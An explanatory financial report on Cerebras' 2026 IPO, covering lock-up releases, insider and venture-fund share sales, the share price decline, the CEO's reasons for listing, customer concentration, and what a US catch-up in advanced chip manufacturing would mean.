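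Many lock-ups end on a single day, but this one ended in steps.

| Release date | Who could sell | Part of each holding | Shares (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Staff below executive level | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| 15 May, if the first close was above $246.05 | Staff below executive level | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| Two trading days after first-quarter results, in June | Directors, executives and outside investors | 15% | 27.7 |
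| 14 August, two trading days after second-quarter results | All | 16.7% | 36.4 |
| 19 August, 2 and 16 September | All | 6.7% each time | 14.6 each time |
| 30 September, 14 and 28 October | All | 8.9% each time | 19.4 each time |
| 9 November at the latest | All | the remaining 21.5% | about 47 |

The $246.05 trigger was 133 percent of the offer price, and the first close easily passed it. Ordinary staff could therefore sell 15 percent of their holdings within two days, while Feldman had to wait for the June results. US securities rules would normally have made many of the staff wait about three months, but Cerebras avoided this wait by registering 6.8 million of their shares for resale on the day of the listing, in its *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026). At the first-day close, the 2.5 million shares released that morning were worth $778 million.

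The lock-up had exceptions. Holders could give shares away, move them into family trusts or, in the case of funds, pass them to their own investors, but the recipients had to follow the same schedule. Holders could also sell at any time to pay tax on options they exercised or on stock awards that vested after the IPO.

By 28 October the schedule had released up to 171 million shares, five times as many as the public had bought in the IPO.

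### Prearranged trading plans

US law forbids executives and directors to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. They often have such information, so many of them sell shares through a plan under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1. They set the amounts, dates or prices of future sales while they have no inside information, and a broker then carries out the plan. Since 2023, they have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first sale.

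A sale under a plan therefore reflects what the seller thought when adopting the plan more than what the seller thought on the day of the sale. Feldman and Lie both adopted their plans on 20 May, six days after the IPO, and the 90 days ended on 18 August. Lie first sold under his plan on 20 August and Feldman on 21 August, neither in response to that week's news.

A sale made under a plan can still reflect what an executive expects of the share price. An executive can generally cancel a plan, so someone who expected the price to soar could have stopped the selling. Executives also choose how much to sell under a plan.

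### What Feldman sold

Executives and directors must report their trades to the SEC on Form 4 within two business days. The table combines Feldman's 21 August report, Cerebras' *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), with the sales listed in InsiderTrades' *CBRS Insider Trading* (2026), a tracker built from these forms.

| Date in 2026 | Shares | Average price | Proceeds | Reason |
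|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 17,990 | $173.06 | $3.1 million | Probably tax |
| 18 August | 26,644 | $222.22 | $5.9 million | Tax |
| 21 August | 237,559 | $199.27 | $47.3 million | Trading plan |
| 4 September | 37,441 | $210.46 | $7.9 million | Probably trading plan |
| Total | 319,634 | $201.02 | $64.3 million | |

The June sale came too early to be part of the plan, and Lie sold shares on the same day to cover tax. The September sale seems to have completed the plan, because the August and September sales total exactly 275,000 shares.

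Under the plans, brokers probably also had to hold some shares until the price reached $210. On 21 August most of the shares Feldman sold went for $196 to $205, but Lie sold only 16,293 that day, all at $210.00 to $210.16, according to Cerebras' filing for him. Both men sold again on 4 September at just over $210. If they did set that minimum, they had decided in May to accept a third less than the first-day close.

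The shares Feldman sold on 21 August came from options, for which he paid $1.5 million. If the September shares also came from options, and he owed tax at the 51 percent rate implied by his stock awards, the two plan sales left him with about $26 million. On 21 August he also gave 50,000 shares, worth about $10 million, to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Such a gift is normally tax-deductible, which would have been useful in a year when he had a large income from options.

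The plan sales took less than 3 percent of Feldman's original stake. InsiderTrades' *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) CEO Sells $47,338,381.93 in Stock* calls the August sale a 93 percent decrease in his position, but that percentage covers only the Class A shares he held directly and ignores millions of Class B shares. The Form 4 makes his remaining stake look too large, because it lists 13.9 million Class B shares still in his name, about 6.4 million more than he owned outright at the IPO. The excess probably consists of awards he had yet to earn.

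Feldman could have sold far more. By 4 September the lock-up had released 45 percent of his holding, about 4.6 million shares. At $200 each, they would have brought in more than $900 million before tax, although selling so many would probably have lowered the price.

### The $296 million of insider sales

Market sites reported that six insiders sold $296 million of stock between June and early September. The entries at InsiderTrades add up to $295.6 million, and those for Feldman's and Lie's largest sales match their Form 4s. Lie sold $168.7 million, more than the other five combined. Feldman was second, followed by chief operating officer Dhiraj Mallick, the directors Steve Vassallo and Eric Vishria, and chief accounting officer Yagnesh Patel.

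At least $214 million of the total, or 72 percent, came from sales under trading plans. At most $41 million came from sales to cover tax on stock awards. Cerebras states in a June filing for Lie that such a sale "does not represent a discretionary transaction". The remaining $41 million came from Vassallo's two sales and the 4 September sales by Feldman and Lie, which were probably made under their trading plans.

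By 27 October the total had reached $415 million. Most of the increase came from Mallick's $80.8 million sale in late September.

On 17 August, entities Vishria controls sold 68,268 shares for $15.7 million under a trading plan, but he also received 110,950 shares from Benchmark, according to iTiger's *Cerebras Systems Inc. Director Eric Vishria net acquired ~78,000 shares* (2026). A headline about the sale alone could mislead, because he ended the day with a larger stake.

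### Shares passed to the funds' investors

Venture funds manage other people's money, often that of universities, foundations and pension funds. When a company they have invested in goes public, they can sell their shares and pay their investors cash, or give the investors the shares. If they give them the shares, which is called a distribution in kind, each investor decides when to sell. The distribution doesn't appear as a sale by the fund, even if the investors sell the same day.

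Benchmark, Foundation and Eclipse all distributed shares. According to Benchmark's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), the firm distributed 963,818 shares to its partners on 24 August, under a plan it had adopted on the day of the IPO. Its early fund still held 8.9 million of its original 14.4 million shares. The 38.4 percent it no longer held equals the portion the lock-up had released by that date, so Benchmark had distributed all the shares it could from that fund. It had kept all the shares it bought in 2025 and 2026.

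Eclipse's holding also fell by 38.4 percent, from 13,466,197 shares in June to 8,295,180 after a distribution on 19 August, according to a Cerebras filing. By the end of September it had 5.3 million left, according to InsiderTrades, a figure that also matches the lock-up schedule almost exactly. Foundation moved a little more slowly. Foundation Capital's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) records a distribution of 1.2 million shares on 21 August, which left the firm with about two-thirds of its original stake.

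Most of these distributions took place while the shares traded at around $200. Eclipse had distributed 8.2 million shares to its investors by 30 September. If they had all sold on receipt, they would have collected about $1.6 billion, 11 times what Eclipse had paid for its whole stake. Those who waited until late November got less than half as much per share. Washington University may have been one of the investors who waited. It held 1.5 million Cerebras shares at the end of September, nearly three times as many as three months before, and probably received many of them from a venture fund. Its Cerebras shares made up half of its reported stock portfolio.

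No sale by Fidelity has come to light. It manages mostly mutual funds, which have no reason to hand shares to their savers.

### The share price after the first day

The next table shows some of the stock's trading prices and the value at each price of the 10.3 million shares that most press reports attributed to Feldman. The prices for June, August, October and 25 September are averages from insiders' sales.

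| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 10.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | $311.07 | $3.20 billion |
| 25 June | $173.06 | $1.78 billion |
| 17 August | $229.77 | $2.37 billion |
| 25 September | $208.97 | $2.15 billion |
| 30 September | about $178 | $1.83 billion |
| 27 October | $115.79 | $1.19 billion |
| 12 November | $97.75 | $1.01 billion |
| 20 November | $82.67 | $0.85 billion |

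Cerebras published its first results as a public company in June. First-quarter revenue had almost doubled from a year earlier to $193.4 million, and the net loss had shrunk to $14.0 million, according to Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026). The company forecast higher second-quarter revenue than analysts expected. But it warned about its profit margins, and the shares fell 9 percent after hours, according to Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* (2026). On 25 June they traded as low as $165, well below the offer price. By the end of the month they were back above $200.

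The second-quarter results, released on 12 August, looked much worse. InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling* reports revenue of $209.9 million, up 74 percent, and a loss of $2.98 a share where analysts had expected $0.21. Much of that loss was probably the accounting cost of stock awards that vested because of the IPO. Investors seem to have treated it that way, since the stock traded at about $218 two days later. The following week Cerebras announced a new computer, the CS-4, which it claims runs AI models up to 30 times faster than systems built on graphics processors. The shares reached $250 on 17 August but opened at $183.91 on 26 August.

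The fall around the start of October was therefore at least the third time the shares had dropped below $185, and this time they stayed there. Insiders sold at about $204 on 29 September. The values institutions reported for their holdings at the end of 30 September imply a price of about $178. Another 19.4 million shares came out of the lock-up the same day, and two more batches of that size followed in October.

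The share price fell 45 percent between 25 September and 27 October. The timing suggests that the extra supply of shares contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Everyone had known the release dates since May, and traders who expect a price to fall on a known day tend to sell before it. The August and September releases, together nearly 80 million shares, had also left the price near $200. The later fall therefore suggests that investors had also lowered their estimate of the company's value.

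Third-quarter results and a contract with Microsoft came in November, but the stock did not make a lasting recovery. On 20 November it was at $82.67, down 55 percent from the offer price and 73 percent from the first-day close. Burleigh's valuation of $21.7 billion on 24 November implies a price of about $91 a share, based on the roughly 237.5 million shares then outstanding.

### The stakes at $82.67

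Feldman lost $2.35 billion on paper between 14 May and 20 November, almost 37 times what he had raised by selling shares. His Cerebras shares alone made him a billionaire only when the price was above $97. His largest award also looked unlikely to vest, because it starts to vest at a market value of $75 billion and the company was worth about $20 billion.

The four largest backers were still far ahead. This table values their original stakes as if they had kept every share.

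| Backer | Value at $82.67 | Gain | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $1.26 billion | $1.23 billion | 34 |
| Benchmark | $1.46 billion | $1.19 billion | 5.4 |
| Eclipse | $1.11 billion | $0.97 billion | 7.7 |
| Fidelity | $1.69 billion | $0.89 billion | 2.1 |

The lower price of $82.67 reversed the order of the top dollar gains. Fidelity's gain went from the largest on the first day to the smallest, because it had paid $800 million for its shares. Foundation had paid so little that nearly all of its remaining value was profit.

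The table understates the outcome for the three venture firms, because their investors received many shares when the price was much higher. If Eclipse's investors sold all the shares they had received by the end of September, and the rest were worth $82.67 each, the total was about 14 times cost instead of 7.7.

OpenAI's warrant for 33.4 million shares fell in value from $10.4 billion to $2.8 billion. OpenAI had probably earned another 5.6 million of those shares in the meantime, because the summer share price was high enough to meet the $40 billion target for Cerebras' market value.

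### Who was below cost

By 20 November, someone who had bought at the IPO price of $185 and held on was down 55 percent, and someone who had paid $350 in the first trade was down 76 percent. The probable Amazon warrant had also lost its immediate value, because it gives the right to buy at $100 a share and the shares were trading below that.

Among the private investors, only those in the last round had a loss on paper. They had paid $89.02 a share in January and February 2026, about $1.01 billion in total. At $82.67, their shares had lost 7 percent of their value, or $72 million. The shares that Benchmark bought in that round through special vehicles had fallen from $225 million to $209 million. Investors in every earlier round had paid $36.23 a share or less and had at least doubled their money.

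It is hard to tell how much Tiger Global, which led the last round, made. If it sold nothing, it had roughly broken even. Its shares were worth 7 percent less than it paid at $82.67, slightly more at the $91 implied by Burleigh's valuation, and 10 percent more at the 12 November close of $97.75. But it may have sold some shares earlier. Under SEC rules, buyers in a private round must usually hold their shares for six months before selling them publicly, so Tiger could probably sell from about August, when the price was more than twice what it had paid. Selling 6 percent of its shares at $200 would have made up for the paper loss on the rest at $82.67, and selling as many as the lock-up allowed would have made it a large profit.

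Employees had paid very little for their options, but staff whose stock awards vested at the IPO owed income tax on a value of $185 a share. Those who kept the shares had paid tax on more than twice what they were worth in November. They could sell and claim a capital loss, but US tax law lets people deduct only a small amount of such losses from ordinary income each year.

### More than a thousand millionaires

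In an interview Burleigh reported on 24 November, Feldman said "we made more than a thousand millionaires". He said he was really proud of this and described making employees wealthy as part of a leader's job. He did not give a date or share price for the count.

Ignoring tax and the cost of exercising options, an employee needed about 3,200 shares to be a millionaire at the first-day close, 5,400 at the offer price and 12,100 at the 20 November price of $82.67. A holding of 5,000 shares was worth $1.56 million at the first-day close and $413,000 on 20 November.

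The lock-up figures allow a rough test of Feldman's claim. The 2.5 million shares released to ordinary staff on the first day were 7.5 percent of their holdings, so together they held about 33 million shares and options. At the first-day close these were worth $10.4 billion, enough for a thousand millionaires even if a few early employees owned most of them. At the late-November price of $82.67 they were worth $2.8 billion, or perhaps $1.5 billion after tax, and a thousand people could each have had $1 million of that only if the holdings were spread unusually evenly. Feldman's number is therefore believable for May but doubtful for late November, unless many of the staff had sold early. They could sell some shares on the first day, and those who sold at the close got almost four times the November price.

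Feldman also told employees not to watch the daily share price, which they can't control, and to think about their jobs. At an earlier employer, his wealth had once changed in a day by more than his father had earned in a lifetime, and for a while his father called every day to ask why the stock was down.

He also advised employees to diversify. He saw no reason for an employee to have 99 percent of their wealth in one stock, and said that selling a little is no judgement on the company. He noted that many private companies let staff sell some shares before an IPO. Cerebras bought back about 590,000 shares in 2025 at roughly $36 each, going by the balances in its Form 10-Q. Anyone who sold then got less than half of even the November price, but had the money while the IPO was still uncertain.

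Employees can follow both pieces of advice if they decide in advance how much to sell and when, as they would in a trading plan. Without such a plan, they have to choose when to diversify, which is hard to do without watching the price. The company's stock purchase plan works against diversifying because it lets staff use their pay to buy more Cerebras shares at a discount of up to 15 percent. Feldman sold a little, as he recommends, but kept about 97 percent of his original stake.

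## Why Feldman said Cerebras went public

Feldman gave his fullest explanation a week after the listing, in *The Story Behind Cerebras’ $63 Billion IPO* (2026), an episode of No Priors, a podcast hosted by the technology investors Elad Gil and Sarah Guo. He described going public as a trade in which a company exchanges venture capitalists for a wider class of investors, "from pros like you to my dad", and accepts strict rules in return for slightly cheaper capital. He also said that large American companies like doing business with other public companies, and that Cerebras could offer investors a business entirely in AI. More than anything, he said, the listing was a chance to move from "corporate adolescence to corporate adulthood".

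Feldman was briefer on the day of the IPO. According to JBizNews, he told CNBC's *Squawk Box* that Cerebras had reached the scale and maturity to enter public markets, and that the opportunity was "enormous". These remarks explain why the company was ready to list but not what it would gain. His two interviews with Fortune were mostly about demand and customers.

Taken together, the remarks amount to an argument with five premises:

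- Customers want more AI computing than the industry can supply.
- Cerebras needs a lot of capital to meet that demand.
- Public markets provide capital on better terms than private investors do.
- A listing reassures large customers.
- Investors had no other way to buy a chip company that works only on AI.

### Whether the demand was real

Feldman said that demand for AI chips is not speculative, according to Nolan and Goldman (2026), in *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double*. He contrasted it with the film *Field of Dreams*, in which a farmer builds a baseball field and hopes people will come. He said that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic already have far more demand than computing capacity. He made a similar case in an interview that 虎嗅网 summarised in Chinese in *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO CEO谈AI基础设施真实需求与供应链挑战* (2026). He argued that construction ran ahead of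 demand in past bubbles, whereas AI construction is behind demand and the whole industry has a backlog of orders.

For Cerebras the claim is literally true. The company had a backlog of $24.6 billion, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Soars, Then Slips, in 2026’s Biggest Tech IPO*. That was 48 times its 2025 revenue, so it was building machines for customers who had already ordered them. But more than $20 billion of the backlog came from OpenAI, which orders computing capacity because it expects its own sales to keep growing. The contract makes OpenAI the one speculating on future demand, but Cerebras still suffers if OpenAI has guessed wrong.

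The demand was also new, less than a year and a half old at the time of the IPO. Feldman told No Priors that Cerebras sold perhaps a dozen of its first-generation systems and about 300 of the second, and that nobody cared how fast the systems were until AI models became useful in 2025.

Feldman's estimate of future demand is much weaker. He told Garfinkle that if each of the world's 47 million software engineers used $100,000 of tokens a year, spending from that use alone would be nearly $5 trillion. (Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process, and providers charge by the token.) The prospectus cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast of $672 billion in 2029 for AI training equipment and the part of the inference market open to Cerebras. Feldman's figure for a single profession is seven times that, and $100,000 is probably more than most of those engineers earn. He admitted that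 no one knows how big the market is.

### What the money was for

Cerebras received $6.22 billion from the IPO after fees and expenses, including the money from the underwriters' extra shares. Apart from the $416 million for staff taxes, Cerebras commits none of it to a specific purpose in the prospectus. It lists working capital, operating expenses and capital expenditure, mentions possible acquisitions, and keeps "broad discretion" over how to spend the money. But on the morning of the listing, Julie Choi, the chief marketing officer, said the company planned to put the new capital into its cloud infrastructure, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras stock nearly doubles on day one*.

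Cerebras needed much more capital than before mainly because of its cloud business. A customer who buys a machine pays for it and usually houses it. When Cerebras rents out the computing instead, it pays for the machine and the data centre space upfront and collects the revenue over several years.

The change was already visible in the accounts. In 2024 Cerebras's operations brought in $452 million of cash despite an operating loss, but in 2025 they used $10 million. Revenue from cloud and other services nearly doubled in 2025 to $151.6 million, but delivering those services cost 70 cents per dollar of revenue, and the gross profit on them fell from $48.1 million to $45.4 million.

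At the same rate, a $20 billion contract with OpenAI would cost about $14 billion to fulfil. Cerebras doesn't need the whole sum in advance, because OpenAI will presumably pay as capacity arrives, and the cost per dollar of revenue may fall as the company grows. But the $2.1 billion it had raised privately since September 2025 would have covered only a small part of the cost. Cerebras had about $8.5 billion, before 2026 spending, from the IPO, its 2026 private round, OpenAI's $1 billion loan and the cash it held at the end of 2025.

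The OpenAI contract also requires Cerebras to deliver the capacity in stages, by set deadlines, across a specified number of data centres. If Cerebras is late, or if the service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract. Cerebras might then have to repay the loan immediately, with interest at 6 percent a year. A large cash reserve makes such a failure less likely, because it lets the company order parts and rent buildings early.

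Money can't remove every obstacle, though. Feldman told No Priors that Cerebras would try to increase manufacturing tenfold in 2026, and SiliconANGLE gives a target of eight to ten times. He explained that to expand, a manufacturing partner has to find power and a building, add production lines and make test equipment, and each step takes time. According to 虎嗅网, he also thinks electricity may be the ultimate limit on AI, and says that local opposition blocks about 40 percent of approved data centres. His main evidence against a bubble is that builders can't keep up with demand. If power and permits are holding them back, extra capital will speed them up only a little.

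### Whether public money was cheaper

The cost of capital is the return that investors require for their money. A company that sells shares gives up part of its future profits, and the higher the share price, the less it gives up to raise the same amount. Public investors may accept a lower return than private ones because they can sell on any trading day.

The share prices seem to support Feldman's explanation. In autumn 2025 Cerebras sold about 30 million shares privately for $1.1 billion. In May 2026 it sold the same number to the public for $5.55 billion. The offering's final total was $6.38 billion from 34.5 million shares. At the $89 price of the early 2026 private round, Cerebras would have had to issue 72 million shares to raise that much.

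But going public doesn't explain the whole increase. The company's valuation had already almost tripled between the last two private rounds. Cerebras then signed preliminary terms with Amazon, so private investors would probably have paid more than $89 by May. Feldman claimed only that listing reduces the cost of capital "a little bit", which is more believable than crediting the listing with the entire fivefold difference in price.

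The size of the IPO is better evidence for his case. He told No Priors that very few companies can raise the sums available on public markets while staying private, and the episode notes name OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Databricks. Cerebras had never raised more than $1.1 billion in a private round.

The capital also turned out to be cheap for the older shareholders. At the 20 November price of $82.67, the 34.5 million shares would have raised $2.9 billion, less than half of what the public paid for them. But the fall makes the next share sale more expensive, and the prospectus lists easier future access to public equity as one of the main purposes of the IPO.

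### Reassuring large customers

Cerebras won its largest customers while it was still private. G42 placed an order of about $1 billion, OpenAI signed in December 2025, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, agreed to terms in March 2026. So none of them required Cerebras to be public already, although OpenAI and AWS may have expected a listing to follow.

Feldman argued that a public company gains credibility because auditors examine its books and customers can read them. That could matter more to ordinary companies, which are less able to test a supplier's hardware and finances themselves. The argument has some force, but Cerebras offered less reassurance than an established public company would. It disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Because Cerebras was a newly listed "emerging growth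 company", its auditor did not have to vouch for those controls. These facts are awkward for Feldman, who has a conviction for circumventing a company's accounting controls, and Garfinkle lists his past among investors' concerns in 2024.

Karl Alomar of the venture firm M13 told Garfinkle that Cerebras still had to prove it could manufacture in volume, deliver on time and support several customers as well as Nvidia does. Going public doesn't prove any of this. Meeting OpenAI's deadlines would probably impress other buyers far more than Cerebras's audited accounts do.

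### A company wholly in AI

Feldman called Cerebras the "first and only for a period of time, AI pure play", meaning a company that earns all its revenue from AI. Nvidia also sells chips for gaming, and AMD makes processors for personal computers.

Taken literally, the claim is too broad. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had been on Nasdaq since March 2025, and the AI chip designer Cambricon had traded in Shanghai since 2020. A fairer claim is that Cerebras was the first large AI-only chipmaker to list in the United States. Even so, investors could already bet on AI chips by buying shares in Nvidia, which got most of its revenue from data centres.

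The scarcity probably helped the share price more than it helped the business. If many investors want a certain kind of company and can buy shares in only one, they may pay more than its prospects justify. Feldman conceded that this advantage was temporary when he used the phrase "for a period of time."

### From G42 to OpenAI

In 2024, investors worried mainly that nearly all of Cerebras's revenue came from G42. By 2025, G42's share had fallen from 85 percent to 24 percent, but another customer in Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had taken its place.

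| Customer | Share of 2024 revenue | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85% | 24% |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University | not disclosed separately | 62% |
| All others | 15% | 14% |

Cerebras acknowledges that G42 and the university count as related parties under accounting rules. The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* therefore treats them as a single group that accounted for about 86 percent of 2025 revenue. On that basis, customer concentration hadn't fallen. But sales to other customers grew from at most $44 million to about $71 million.

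Feldman told Nolan and Goldman that public investors understand companies such as Cerebras and Nvidia because the large customers are the ones ahead in AI and paying for the computing. In the interview summarised by 虎嗅网, he called the OpenAI order a huge advantage rather than a concentration risk, because a supplier has to serve one large customer well before it can win others.

Serving G42 probably did help Cerebras win OpenAI as a customer. Feldman told No Priors that G42's order let the company rebuild its supply chain and test its machines in large clusters that it could not have afforded to build for itself. When OpenAI became interested in the summer of 2025, Cerebras was ready for its trials. The two companies signed preliminary terms on the night before Thanksgiving and the full contract on 24 December.

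But this argument about growth doesn't address what happens if the customer leaves. OpenAI accounts for more than 80 percent of the backlog, and the two Abu Dhabi customers accounted for nearly the same share of 2025 revenue. The contract mostly replaced dependence on the Abu Dhabi customers with dependence on OpenAI.

The OpenAI contract changed the kind of risk Cerebras faced. Cerebras needs US export permission to supply the Emirates, so a change in US policy could have stopped most of its sales. OpenAI is an American company with a multi-year commitment, so political trouble is less likely to interrupt its orders. But OpenAI could run short of money, choose another supplier or cancel if Cerebras delivers late. Cerebras had not yet recorded any revenue from the contract when it listed.

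OpenAI has also lent money to Cerebras and holds a warrant for its shares, so trouble between the companies could affect sales, debt and the share price at once. Nvidia, the comparison Feldman chose, has several giant customers that compete with one another for its chips.

The OpenAI contract makes it harder for Cerebras to find other large customers. Cerebras warns in the prospectus that the contract restricts it from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. If those competitors include Anthropic, Cerebras may be unable to serve one of the two companies Feldman gave as examples of unmet demand.

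AWS offers a better chance of spreading the risk, because it can resell Cerebras computing to many businesses. Under the March terms, it will be the first big cloud company to install Cerebras machines in its own data centres, starting with a lease of several years. AWS earns the right to buy the warrant's 2.7 million shares at $100 each mainly by purchasing far more than the first lease covers. But the two companies still had to negotiate the full contract at the time of the IPO, and AWS also obtained exclusivity terms.

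### Why the first attempt ended

The Abu Dhabi connection also delayed the first IPO, because the US conducted a security review of G42's planned share purchase. The two companies withdrew their application, and the deadline for the purchase passed in April 2025. JBizNews incorrectly writes that the review "was ultimately closed without action, allowing the IPO to proceed".

The review therefore explains why Cerebras didn't list in late 2024 or early 2025, but not why the company withdrew its filing in October 2025, about six months after the review ended.

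Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, attributes the withdrawal to a change of strategy, from selling chips directly to running a cloud. This explanation is partly convincing. Cerebras launched its inference cloud in August 2024, a month before the first filing, so the filing could include little about how the new business was doing. But the change was still mostly a plan in 2025, when hardware brought in 70 percent of revenue, down from 73 percent the year before.

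The availability of private money best fits the timing of the withdrawal. Cerebras withdrew the filing days after raising $1.1 billion, and Feldman then discussed both decisions on the 20VC podcast episode *Cerebras CEO, Andrew Feldman on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025). He had only postponed the listing. On 24 October, Schwab Network's *Cerebras Systems CEO on Potential IPO & Competing with NVDA* (2025) reported that the company was still focusing on going public.

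Cerebras was consistent in raising private money in October and public money in May, because its need for money and its share price had both changed. In October it had no OpenAI contract to finance. At the private price of $36.23 a share, it would also have had to issue 176 million shares to raise as much as the IPO later did, nearly doubling its share count.

### Staff, funds and a crowded calendar

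Feldman said less about the people who wanted to sell their shares. He told No Priors that the usual four-year schedule for Silicon Valley stock options dates from a time when start-ups went public in about four years. Cerebras took ten years, and it let employees sell some shares privately before the IPO. He considered that only reasonable for people who bet much of their careers on one company.

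Those sales relieved some of the pressure to list, but many employees also held stock awards that depended on an IPO or a similar event. If an award expired before one took place, the employee got nothing from it. The listing met the last condition for about 4.8 million such shares, worth $888 million before tax at the offer price.

The earliest venture investors had waited just as long, and venture funds typically last about ten years. Feldman acknowledged the problem but said companies can find ways around it without listing. Even so, a public market made the summer's distributions much more useful to the funds' investors, who could sell the shares at once.

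Selling the whole company could have paid staff and investors sooner. Futuriom's *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (2026) reports that Arm and SoftBank, the Japanese group that controls Arm, offered to buy Cerebras weeks before the listing and that Cerebras turned them down. JBizNews, citing Bloomberg, reports only that the two explored an acquisition. If there was a firm offer, the refusal suggests that quick cash was not the directors' main aim. They may have wanted independence, as Feldman's talk of corporate adulthood implies, or expected a higher price from public investors. It is hard to tell which without knowing how much was bid.

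None of this explains why Cerebras listed in May. One likely reason is that much larger companies were about to compete for the same investors. SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI company xAI, was due to list in June, and JBizNews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were widely expected to explore offerings within a year. By listing first, Cerebras could sell its shares while investors had few other new AI stocks to buy.

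The OpenAI contract is at least as good an explanation for the IPO's timing. Cerebras filed confidentially soon after signing it. The contract gave the company a reason to raise billions of dollars quickly and investors a reason to provide the money.

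## What it would mean for US chip manufacturing to catch up

The IPO gave Cerebras money to order more processors, but only one contract chipmaker, TSMC, makes them. Most of TSMC's chip factories are in Taiwan. On the day of the listing, Feldman reportedly warned that expanding advanced chip manufacturing in the United States could take 10 to 15 years.

### What Feldman said

The estimate comes from Lahiri (2026), *Cerebras CEO warns US chip manufacturing catch-up may take 15 years*, a one-paragraph news summary on the investment app Pluang. It gives complex supply chains and infrastructure needs as the reasons. Pluang labels it "pluang ai news", which suggests that software condensed a longer article. The summary doesn't quote Feldman directly or name the interview, so his wording is available only secondhand.

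The headline also differs from the text below it, giving only 15, the pessimistic end of the range, and replacing "expanding" with "catch-up". Any new fab expands a country's chip industry, but catching up requires reaching a rival that keeps improving. Feldman may have said either. According to the summary, he also described AI computing in space as another decade-long effort, so he was probably speaking in round numbers.

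That month, Feldman told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that a fab costs $30 billion to $40 billion and takes five or six years to build, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip* (2026). He said the US has to stay committed for 20 or 25 years because it needs "a whole trajectory of fabs", each at the cutting edge of its time, and the suppliers around them. In another interview that month, 20VC's *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026), he said that when the US let chipmaking leave, it lost the supporting industries along with the fabs, according to the Chinese version by 虎嗅网.

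If each fab takes five or six years to build, 10 to 15 years is enough time to build two or three in a row. So Feldman probably meant more than opening a first advanced fab, which by his own figures would take about half as long. But he didn't say what would count as catching up, and there are at least four reasonable definitions.

### Four meanings of catching up

| Meaning | The US has caught up when | Measure |
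|---|---|---|
| Output | US fabs make an agreed share of the world's leading-edge chips | Percent of wafers, by location of the fab |
| Process | US fabs start using each new manufacturing process when Taiwan's do | Months of delay |
| Cost | A US wafer costs about as much as an identical one from Taiwan | Percent difference |
| Complete chain | The US can also do the packaging and supply the chemicals and tools | Percent of inputs available at home |

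Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced processes in volume production. Chipmakers name these processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation that fits more transistors into the same area. The numbers no longer measure any part of the chip.

*Chips for America* (Yung and Harrison, 2025) credits TSMC with more than 90 percent of leading-edge chips. That figure can't be converted directly into a share for Taiwan or the US, because chips that TSMC makes in Arizona count toward both its share and American output. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that the US had about 10 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2022, but none of the capacity for processors below 10 nanometres. The advanced share has since risen above zero, because TSMC started volume production in Arizona in late 2024 and Intel brought its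 newest process into production there in 2025.

The time needed to catch up also depends on the target chosen. Enough advanced chips for the US military would be a tiny share of world output, while enough for the American AI industry would be a very large one. Ten to 15 years could be far more time than the military target requires, but too little to supply the AI industry.

At the end of 2025 TSMC was making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and had just begun volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. The 3-nanometre generation lies between them, so Arizona was two generations behind. TSMC had started making 4-nanometre chips in Taiwan in 2022, two to three years before it did so in Arizona.

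It makes more sense to compare US and Taiwanese chip manufacturing by what customers can buy in volume than by when each country began producing its most advanced chips. By start date, the US had roughly caught up, because Intel's 18A process, which Intel puts in the same class as TSMC's 2-nanometre process, went into production in Arizona in the same year that TSMC's did in Taiwan. But Intel was using 18A mainly for its own processors, and a chip designer looking for an outside manufacturer still had much better options in Taiwan.

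AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost her company between 5 and 20 percent extra. That price difference also depends on TSMC's profit margin and American subsidies, so the cost of making the wafers could differ by more.

A fab's cost per wafer depends heavily on how busy it is. If a fab costs $35 billion, the middle of Feldman's range, and processes 50,000 wafers a month for ten years, the initial investment comes to about $5,800 a wafer. At half that volume it comes to $11,700. A new American fab with few customers would therefore look expensive even if its staff and machines were as productive as those in Taiwan.

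For AI chips, though, a moderate premium hardly matters. Feldman's count of about 300 second-generation systems and Cerebras's revenue in those years suggest a price of around $1 million per system. Each system contains one wafer. Even if that wafer cost $50,000, a 20 percent premium would add only $10,000, or 1 percent of the system's price. The premium would matter much more to makers of cheap chips.

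Catching up could mean having the complete supply chain in the US. No single national figure measures this, because the chain has hundreds of inputs and a shortage of any one can stop a fab. Fabs need helium, for example, which conflict around the Strait of Hormuz had made scarce in 2026. Feldman told Odd Lots that the shortage hadn't affected Cerebras and that he left such problems to his manufacturing partners. The US is a major helium producer, so it is better placed than Taiwan for this input.

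Taiwan doesn't have a complete domestic supply chain either. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, from ASML in the Netherlands. Many of its other tools come from the US and Japan, and Japan also supplies many of the chemicals. If catching up means matching Taiwan, the US doesn't need a complete domestic chain, which no country has for advanced chips.

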